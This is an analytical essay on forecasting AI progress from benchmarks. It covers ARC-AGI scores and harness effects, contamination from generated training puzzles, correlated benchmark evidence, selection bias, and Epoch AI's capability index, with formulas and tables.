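### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet built ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, to put his definition into practice. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the rule is to slide a red shape until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then applies the rule to a new grid and draws the answer cell by cell. Two people who tried the private puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them.

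Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) kept the format in *ARC-AGI-2* but combined several rules in each puzzle. They tested 407 members of the public, who solved 66% of the grids they attempted. Every puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people. The often-quoted human score of 100% therefore means that someone in the group solved each puzzle, and an AI that scores 70% can beat the average person.

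The table gives notable scores in order of date for each version.

| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Program search | 20% | |
| 1 | Early 2024 | Previous record | 34% | |
| 1 | Late 2024 | Contest winner | 53.5% | |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 76% | $200 |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, more computing | 88% | $20,000 |
| 1 | Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |
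| 2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% | |
| 2 | November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| 2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| 2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, special harness | 54% | $31 |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | $475 |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $342 |

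Scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely improved as language models grew larger. Developers scaled the models up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the record stood at about 34%. The record rose quickly once systems began to adapt during the test, either by reasoning at length or by training briefly on the demonstrations.

The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the higher scores look like better learning from few examples. The systems also used very different amounts of computing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost by more than a factor of 1,000. o3 scored 76% and cost almost 400 times as much per puzzle as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 98%, so anyone tracking efficiency in dollars would have seen a large improvement even after accuracy was close to its ceiling.

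Weaknesses in the test also raised some ARC-AGI-1 scores. In 2020, entries that mostly used brute-force search together solved 49% of the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that contests had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles, and that each score could reveal a little about them.

### Training on similar puzzles

A developer who can't see the hidden puzzles can still train a model on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, describes the method. A model invents puzzles, solves them and checks the solutions, and the developer trains it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of the kinds the test might contain. Chollet had wanted to avoid tasks for which data can be generated at will, but by 2025 models could generate puzzles like these.

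The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, on purpose or by accident. It cites reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think matched 3 to "green" and 6 to "magenta", the benchmark's own colours, although the prompt contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC-AGI material, but not that Google generated puzzles for the purpose.

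Contest entrants use this kind of practice openly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVARC, the winner on ARC-AGI-2, relied heavily on generated puzzles. Its score of 24% is an achievement for a small model, but the three demonstrations in each puzzle were a tiny part of the relevant data it learned from.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately unlike them.

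The score depends on how many actions a system takes. If people typically need h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, it gets (h/a)² for the level, up to a cap. A system that needs twice as many actions as people do gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels get zero.

This comes close to Chollet's comparison at a fixed level of skill, but different performances can produce similar total scores. A system that finished every level with 26% more actions than people would score about 63%, while one that matched people on the first four of five levels and failed the last would score 67%.

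The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, with ten people per game, and kept only games that at least two people finished. The human baseline for a level is the median among people who completed it. Leaving out those who got stuck makes people look somewhat more efficient than they are.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow at first, then extremely fast. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, no better than the best model at the benchmark's launch. GPT-6 Astra's results followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish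 the games.

The 37-point gap between the two harnesses comes mainly from memory. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes, so it uses extra actions to rediscover things it had already worked out. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. With the reasoning setting turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, against 35.2% in the Standard harness.

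OpenAI had found the same problem earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol finishing all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

Scores used to track sample efficiency over time must come from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous increase for a few months.

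Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. A forecaster should disregard such a figure unless it comes from private games, because the foundation distributes a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

Astra's runs cost $26,098 and $18,817 for 55 games, or $475 and $342 per game. The foundation paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra can learn these games from less experience than a person needs, but it costs roughly 27 to 37 times as much per game.

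The ARC-AGI-3 history may end there, because the adapter score of 99.9% leaves later models almost no room to improve. thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's November 2026 launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra, and ARC-AGI-3 isn't one of them.

### What the rapid fall is worth

Systems took about five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think after 11 months. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra passed 85% after just over five months, if the Provider Adapter counts. These times suggest that laboratories now overcome this kind of weakness much faster than in 2020. However, this comparison covers only three versions, and ARC-AGI was already famous when the later two came out, so they attracted far more effort.

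The choice of harness can determine whether an update raises or lowers the estimated pace. Suppose a forecaster expected ARC-AGI-3 to reach 90% after about 21 months, four times as long as it took with the Provider Adapter. With the earlier values of τ = ln 2 and σ = ln 3, Astra's adapter score raises the estimated pace to about 1.5. If only the Standard harness counts, the benchmark was still unsolved on that day, and the estimate falls to about 0.9. The adapter seems better for predicting what people can do with a model, since they can use the adapter's features too.

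The case for a smaller σ, as for a convincing few-shot result, depends on how much Astra had practised on similar games. On ARC-AGI-1 and 2, the signs of such practice are strong enough to keep σ at ln 3. ARC-AGI-3 deserves somewhat more credit, because its private games differ from the public ones and a player has to discover the goal. But developers had the public games for months and could have generated many more in the same style. The games also have fixed rules and clear endings, which would limit the credit even without such practice. ARC Prize says Astra's result is meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

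A few systems avoid the problem by learning almost everything during the test. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, has 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights on each puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, and solves 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Practice on similar puzzles can't have inflated that score, although the designers' knowledge of the puzzle format may have. If researchers keep testing systems like this under the same rules, forecasters will get a much cleaner record of how well systems learn from a few demonstrations than the main leaderboard can provide.

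## Combining the dates of many benchmarks

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and, with one of two harnesses, on ARC-AGI-3. A forecaster who expected both benchmarks to last longer now has two early dates, but both come from the same model. If OpenAI had finished that model six months later, both dates might have been six months later too. Ten early solutions can also share a single cause, so they are usually much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

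### What moves many dates at once

A larger model tends to do better at almost everything. A new training method can raise scores in several fields at once, as training models to reason at length did for mathematics and programming. More spending can pay for both. The forecaster's method can also be a shared cause of error. Someone who sets ten expected dates by extending the same trend in computing power will get all ten wrong in the same direction if that trend changes.

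Whether a shared cause counts as pace or noise depends on what is being forecast. Suppose a new method helps with any task whose answers a computer can check, so many benchmarks are solved early. Those early dates mostly reflect real progress if the forecast is about when AI will write most software, but they all overstate progress, for the same reason, if it is about when AI could manage a company.

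To allow for this, we can split the noise in the single-benchmark formula into two parts. For benchmark i:

ln(Eᵢ / Aᵢ) = ln m + s + uᵢ

Here E and A are the expected and actual waits and m is the pace multiplier, as before. The error s is common to all the benchmarks, and uᵢ affects only benchmark i. If the noise on each benchmark has variance σ², and s accounts for a fraction ρ of it, then the noise on any two benchmarks has a correlation of ρ. Averaging over n benchmarks shrinks only the second part:

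variance of the average noise = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

We would get the same variance from a smaller number k of independent benchmarks:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This k is the effective number of benchmarks. The estimate of the pace then works as it did for a single benchmark, with σ²/k in place of σ²:

estimated ln m = τ² / (τ² + σ²/k) × average of ln(E / A)

An illustrative forecaster uses the earlier values, τ = ln 2 and σ = ln 3, and sees every benchmark solved in a quarter of the expected time. The table gives the estimated pace.

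| Number of benchmarks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 3.03 | 2.26 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| No limit | 4.00 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.59 |

Ten independent benchmarks would raise the estimate to about 3. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, ten benchmarks count as 1.8 independent ones and raise the estimate to about 1.8. The effective number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 here, and the estimate never exceeds 1.85, however many benchmarks the forecaster adds. The second and third benchmarks raise the estimate more than all the later ones combined.

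The correlation also makes the estimate much less certain. With independent benchmarks, the 90% interval for the pace runs from 1.8 to 5.0, so the forecaster can be almost sure that progress is faster than expected. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from 0.75 to 4.3, and there is still a 14% chance that progress is slower than expected.

### A mixed record

Suppose instead that models solved seven of the ten benchmarks in a quarter of the expected time, and the other three in twice the expected time. The average of ln(E/A) falls from 1.39 to 0.76. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimated pace is about 1.4. The seven early benchmarks alone would give an estimate of nearly 1.8, so leaving out the three late ones would roughly double the apparent speed-up.

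The variance of ln(E/A) across benchmarks should be about (1 − ρ)σ², because the pace and the shared error shift every benchmark by the same amount. If σ is ln 3, the variance should be about 0.6 when ρ is 0.5 and 1.2 when ρ is 0. It is 1.0 in the mixed example, which suggests that the errors are less correlated than the forecaster assumed or that σ is too small, but ten results are too few to tell which.

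When all ten benchmarks are solved early by the same factor, the spread is zero. Either a faster pace or a shared error would produce this agreement, so the forecaster can't distinguish them from the dates alone. The forecaster's prior beliefs about τ, σ and ρ determine how much of the average surprise to attribute to the pace.

It also matters which benchmarks were late. If the seven early ones all test mathematics and the three late ones all test robotics, an overall pace of 1.4 describes neither field. For example, in the 2021 Hypermind contest, language models did better than forecast, while resistance to altered images did worse. When fields differ like this, a forecaster should estimate a pace for each and use the one for the field closest to the ability being forecast.

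### How closely scores move together

Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so benchmarks from different fields are only somewhat more independent. Some pairs have only about five models in common, which makes their correlations imprecise. Benchmarks that cover many years of models also correlate more, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on nearly everything.

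In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for patterns behind such correlations. He took benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, and ran a principal component analysis. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and its main weights were all positive and fairly even, so he calls it general capability.

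The second component was only borderline significant when he compared it with components from random data. It gives positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to benchmarks of video and visual puzzles and to FrontierMath Tier 4. A colleague immediately recognised it as "Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Ho and colleagues found something similar in the errors of their one-number scale. It predicted scores that were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high for several Claude models on GeoBench, which uses images.

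Burnham's more important question is why one component explains so much. In his "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In his "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Both worlds produce about the same correlations, but ten early solutions are a good sign for untested abilities if the world is deep. If it is contingent, they provide little evidence about abilities that developers haven't trained for. Burnham considers the second component weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

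Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the table was empty. His main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. The first component explained 90% of the variation. He then subtracted each benchmark's straight-line trend over release dates, leaving only differences from the typical model of the same date. The first component still explained 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

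At a correlation of 0.71, these five benchmarks have an effective number of 1.3. Krakauer reports an "effective dimensionality" of about 1.6, which looks like the same quantity but is calculated from the squared correlations. It measures how many separate patterns the scores contain, and using it here would overstate how much evidence they provide about the pace of progress.

Krakauer found that models that did unusually well on MATH for their general level also tended to do well on GPQA Diamond, and the same was true of GSM8K and HumanEval. The general component explained much less of the variation among the four newest models, which is partly why he concludes that abilities are becoming more diverse as developers specialise. But those models were released close together, which tends to lower correlations for the reason Epoch AI gives.

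*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026, a larger dataset that is also more consistent because one organisation runs all the tests. It had 12 benchmarks and 421 usable configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional tasks and banking workflows. Zhu fixed four hypotheses in advance and tested them on the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

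The first test was a factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but uses only the variation that benchmarks share. Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than those found in random data of the same size. Only one factor met this criterion, and the work benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. When he extracted three factors anyway, to see how dominant the first was, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. Adjusting for release date lowered this to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points was just short of the 15 he had predicted, and its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7.

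In the second test, Zhu checked whether one number is enough for prediction. He hid each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically significant and also appeared on most of the other benchmarks, but three factors did worse than the average when he used prediction methods based on decision trees.

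So Zhu's two tests give different results on whether there is more than one dimension, and the first conflicts with Krakauer's account of growing diversity. Zhu's sample is larger and includes newer models, so it should probably get more weight. But many of his configurations are the same model at different settings. The number of factors also depends heavily on the rule for keeping them. Zhu cites earlier studies that found one, three and eight factors.

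Burnham's first component explains much less of the variance than those in the other two studies, perhaps because his benchmarks include video and computer use. In all three studies, though, a set of benchmarks provides far less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated benchmarks would, so the difference matters less to a forecaster.

Solution dates depend on the best scores, which may be the least reliable. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed over 4,000 open models on six benchmarks in *AI Cartography*. The structure that worked best had a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. When they ranked the models by the general factor, controlling for who had submitted them and how they were tuned, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The overall order changed much less. Many of these models are variants of the same few originals,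 so the problem may be smaller among the leading commercial models.

Which benchmarks are solved first can also depend on which laboratory leads. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond across 34 models, but the relationship differed by laboratory. Each point gained on SWE-bench Verified came with 1.15 points on GPQA Diamond at Google and only 0.23 at DeepSeek. Each laboratory's figure is based on a handful of releases.

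### From scores to dates

These correlations compare scores across models, whereas the ρ in the formula is the correlation between errors in predicted dates after accounting for the pace. Two unrelated skills that both improve every year will have highly correlated scores, even if an early solution in one gives no information about the other. Subtracting the trend over time fixes this, but large and small models released in the same month still differ on almost every benchmark, and that difference has little to do with when records are broken.

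Forecast errors are more direct evidence of the correlation. In the 2025 survey, models gained almost twice as much as expected on Cybench but just over half as much as expected on SWE-bench Verified, so errors in the same year are not perfectly correlated. A few benchmarks are not enough to estimate the correlation precisely, and 0.5 is a guess.

The exact value of ρ matters less once it is fairly high. For the ten benchmarks in the table, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the estimated pace only from 1.79 to 1.57. Treating the benchmarks as independent is the worst mistake, because lowering ρ from 0.2 to zero raises the estimate from 2.26 to 3.03.

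### Which benchmarks get counted

The formula assumes that the forecaster chose the benchmarks without regard to how they turned out. In practice, people hear about a benchmark when a model solves it. Suppose there are 30 benchmarks, each with an expected wait of eight years, and progress is exactly as fast as expected. With σ at ln 3, models will still solve about three of them within two years. If the news covers only these three, progress will look much faster than expected.

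The remedy is to list the benchmarks, with an expected date for each, before the results arrive. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) similarly proposes that AI developers announce in advance which results would suggest a substantial increase in a model's chemical or biological risk. A forecaster can add benchmarks later, counting the wait for each from the day it was added, but shouldn't remove any because they have become boring or embarrassing.

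The calculation also has to include unsolved benchmarks. Suppose the list has ten benchmarks, each with an expected wait of eight years, and after two years models have just solved three. With a correlation of 0.5, the three solutions alone give an estimated pace of 1.7. Adding the other seven, using the censored likelihood applied earlier to a single benchmark, lowers the estimate to about 1.3.

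A second problem is that people build new benchmarks to be hard for current models. Burnham suspects that a benchmark gets more attention when the top models do badly on it. Choosing questions that a model fails can make its first score misleadingly low. For example, researchers might write 1,000 questions, of which a model always answers 500 correctly and has a 30% chance of answering each of the others correctly. If they keep only the questions it gets wrong, about 350, its first score is 0%, but it would get about 30% if it took the test again.

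A forecaster who took the 0% at face value would expect too long a wait for every benchmark built this way. These benchmarks would then be solved earlier than forecast for the same reason, which is another reason to assume a high ρ. It helps to retest the current model on the finished benchmark, preferably along with a model that the designers didn't use to select questions. The list should also include some tests not designed around AI, such as professional exams and mathematics contests.

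The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) applies this worry to broader measures of progress. Epoch's capability index and METR's time horizon both seem to show progress speeding up in 2024, but they may not confirm each other independently, because they may share a fault. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which the new reasoning models were especially good. METR's suite likewise moves from very short software actions to longer tasks at about the point where its trend steepens. If the harder tests separate models more sharply, both trends could steepen without any change in the underlying pace. The post acknowledges that the evidence is far from conclusive.

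Laboratories also choose which results to publish, and *GardenBench* (2026) points out that they can report only the benchmarks on which a model does well. A missing score is hard to interpret, though. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU or MATH-500. These models would very likely have done well, since others had already come close to the maximum on both. Developers may also leave out a benchmark because it costs too much to run or doesn't suit their marketing.

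Choosing a favourable version of the model is a related problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Meta entered an "experimental" Llama 4 Maverick on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. Meta had tuned this version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the model released to the public. The report also notes that outside testers often get much lower scores than developers do.

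The best protection against this bias is to take scores from an organisation that runs every model on the same benchmarks. When no such score exists, the forecaster should record the result as unknown. Treating it as a failure would make progress look slower than it is, and dropping the benchmark would bring back the bias.

Even a list compiled honestly may contain far more mathematics and programming than anything else, because answers in those fields are easy to check. Suppose models solve eight mathematics benchmarks in a quarter of the expected time, while one robotics benchmark and one video benchmark take exactly as long as expected. Suppose also that errors correlate at 0.8 within a field and 0.3 between fields. The estimated pace is then 1.5 if every benchmark counts equally and 1.2 if every field counts equally. The second estimate is close to the 1.3 that the statistically best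 weights would give.

Benchmarks can also be grouped by models' results instead of by subject. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* starts from Epoch's data on 577 models and 50 benchmarks, and groups benchmarks together if the same models do well on them. This can show that two benchmarks on different subjects are nearly duplicates, although the groups may change as new models are released. Successive versions of one benchmark, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, should normally share one vote.

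The choice of benchmarks can greatly affect the estimated pace of progress even when it barely affects the ranking of models. Zhu mentions a price index for AI based on benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998) but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Forecasters should therefore calculate the pace with and without the doubtful benchmarks, and report both figures if they differ.

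## Placing benchmarks and models on one scale

A forecaster can also measure the pace of progress without calculating a separate surprise for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, use all the available scores to place every model and benchmark on a single scale. The pace of progress is how fast the best models move up this scale. A forecaster can use that pace and an unsolved benchmark's distance above the best models to estimate when it will be solved.

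Chess works similarly. Both players and puzzles have ratings, so we can estimate a player's chance of solving a puzzle they have never seen.

### Fitting the scale

The whole method comes from one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

A model's predicted score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. If C is 2, D is 1.5 and α is 2, the predicted score is σ(1), or 73%. Scores rise quickly with capability on a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard, which has a large α, and more slowly on one that mixes easy and hard tasks, which has a small α.

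Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the table was empty. The method can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model has a score only on MMLU and a new one only on FrontierMath. Models with scores on both show how much harder FrontierMath is, which puts the old and new models on the same scale. The researchers left out systems built for one particular benchmark, as well as models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which provide few such links.

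The fit starts with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1. A standard least-squares program then adjusts all of them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for large values (L2 regularisation). Without the penalty, the estimated difficulty of a benchmark on which every model scored 0% would grow without limit, because a higher difficulty would always fit slightly better.

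Different sets of numbers can fit the same scores equally well. Adding 10 to every capability C and every difficulty D leaves C − D the same, and doubling every C and D while halving every slope α leaves α(C − D) the same. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1.

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. OpenAI's o1-mini is about halfway between them at 2.16. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, yet the capability of the best models rises roughly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress at that rate.

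### From capability to a solution date

If the best model has capability C and the frontier rises by g units a year, the wait until a benchmark reaches score p is:

years = (D + logit(p) / α − C) / g

For an illustrative benchmark 1.1 units above the best model, with α = 4 and g = 0.55:

- The best model now scores about 1%.
- Capability reaches the benchmark's difficulty in 1.1 / 0.55 = 2 years, when the score is 50%.
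- logit(90%) is 2.20, and 2.20 / 4 is another 0.55 units, so 90% takes one more year.

If α were 2, going from 50% to 90% would take two years instead of one. The 90% date also varies with g, from 2.5 to 3.7 years away across the interval for g. Epoch AI publishes a fitted curve for each benchmark in its own version of the scale, so a forecaster can look up the expected score at a given capability.

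The slope, α, is hardest to estimate when a benchmark is new. Suppose the best model scores 2%. If α is 1, the benchmark's difficulty is 3.9 units above the model's capability, and models will take about seven years to reach 50%. If α is 4, the gap is 1.0 unit and they will take less than two years. Both values fit the 2% score exactly. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all the scores were still on the flat part of the curve.

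FrontierMath Tier 4, among the hardest benchmarks on their scale, supports this. The best score rose from about 5% to 98% in fourteen months. If models improved by 0.55 units a year, that rise would require a slope of nearly 11. Either the slope was that steep, or models improved faster at mathematics than in general. Epoch's corrections to faulty problems also explain some of the rise. A forecaster with only a few low scores should therefore try several slopes.

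### How well the scale predicts

For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predicted and actual scores had an average R² of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. For those with more than 40 scores, the average was 0.81. The method was fitted to these same scores, so this is a weaker test than predicting new results.

As a better test, Ho and colleagues used capability to predict something outside the table, METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and so few points can easily fall on a line by chance.

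The fitted line implies that a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months. (The paper's main text gives five months, but its own formula gives 4.1.)

They also checked how a forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have turned out. A straight line through the earlier data would have slightly underestimated the best models of the following year. They chose that date to make the test hard. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, later that month, and every model that set a capability record after that was a reasoning model. The small error is encouraging, but this is one test over one year.

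A trend line also doesn't explain what is driving the progress. To separate better methods from larger training runs, Ho and colleagues used:

C = k ln F + b

F is the computing power used in training, k is how much capability increases with that computing power, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share the same methods. It averages 0.168 across the families. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

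With this estimate, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stopped growing. Models would then reach 50% on the illustrative benchmark 1.1 units away in about 3.7 years instead of two. But the three families gave very different values of k, and the yearly rise at fixed compute could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units. That puts the date between two and 11 years away, a range too wide to be of much use.

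### Detecting a change of pace

An average of 0.55 units a year can hide a recent acceleration. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon their method would detect one. They generated benchmark scores for hypothetical models whose capability suddenly began to grow faster while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising steadily. Then they fitted the scale to those scores and drew two straight lines through the best models' capabilities, estimating from the data where the first line should end and the second begin. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first.

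With moderate noise and all models speeding up together, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had by far the largest effect on detection time. An eightfold increase from the lowest noise level made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly quicker to detect than a doubling.

The method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the pace hadn't changed. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

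Such an alarm is only weak evidence that the pace has doubled. For example, if a forecaster starts with a 10% probability of a recent doubling, and the method catches 90% of real doublings with a false alarm rate of 38%, then by Bayes' rule an alarm raises the probability to only 21%. No alarm lowers it to about 2%. The method is therefore better at ruling out a large acceleration than at confirming one, if the real data are no noisier than the simulated data.

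On the real scores, the best-fitting break was in April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that the researchers had set. The choice between these slopes and the overall average affects a forecast more than the statistical interval around 0.55 does. For the benchmark 1.1 units away, the wait until 50% is 3.1 years on the older slope and 1.6 on the newer one. The newer slope seems the better default because it describes more recent models, but some weight should go to the average in case the break isn't real.

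### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Since October 2025, Epoch AI has published an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be included. The index replaces the WinoGrande convention with more familiar reference points. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. These models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is worth about 24 ECI points and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points. (The conversion is rough, because the two scales use different reasoning settings for GPT-5.)

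A Bayesian model, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, has also replaced the original least-squares fit. It estimates how uncertain each result is. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for some of the models that set records.

| Released | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
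| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | Fixed by definition |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

From September 2024 the record rose almost linearly, by 14 points a year, while the best models without long reasoning improved by only 6. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the change of pace to April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before and 15 after. It also finds that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

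The break comes in April, five months before the release of reasoning models, so their release can't explain it. But the date may not mean much, because the record barely moved in the year after GPT-4, and a line that bends upwards at the end of that pause will naturally fit well. The pause itself is also uncertain, because GPT-4's interval covers more than nine points. If its true score was 122, the record rose by more than four points before Claude 3 Opus, and there was hardly a pause.

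Progress in the first half of 2026 was close to the trend. Between GPT-5.2 Pro in December and Claude Fable 5 in June, the record rose by 7.4 points, a rate of 15 a year. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, more than five months of progress at the usual rate, so the index is too imprecise to show a modest change of pace over six months.

Later scores suggest faster progress. Globaia, which charts AI progress using Epoch's data, puts the record at 174. If this score dates from mid-November 2026, around the time OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, the trend of 14 points a year from o1-mini would have given about 167, so the best models would be half a year ahead of it.

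However, Globaia's figures come from a different edition of the index. That edition combines more than fifty benchmarks, up from the 41 listed in Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gives GPT-4 a score of 122 instead of 126. Subtracting June's 162.5 from 174 suggests growth of 26 points a year, but some of that increase may come from new estimates for old models. To tell whether the pace changed, a forecaster needs the June and November scores from the same edition. Without them, the index shows a normal first half of the year and a possible acceleration in the second.

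In April 2026, the odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174, higher than the 14-point trend's projection of about 170 for the end of December. The question uses the scores Epoch publishes at year's end, even if Epoch has changed the method or the benchmarks, so traders were forecasting Epoch's revisions as well as AI progress.

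### What one number leaves out

The factor analyses in the previous section suggest that one number captures most of the differences between models, but the remaining differences may matter to a forecaster interested in one field. Ho and colleagues' method would predict the same date for two benchmarks with equal difficulty and slope, even if developers were working hard on one benchmark's field and ignoring the other's.

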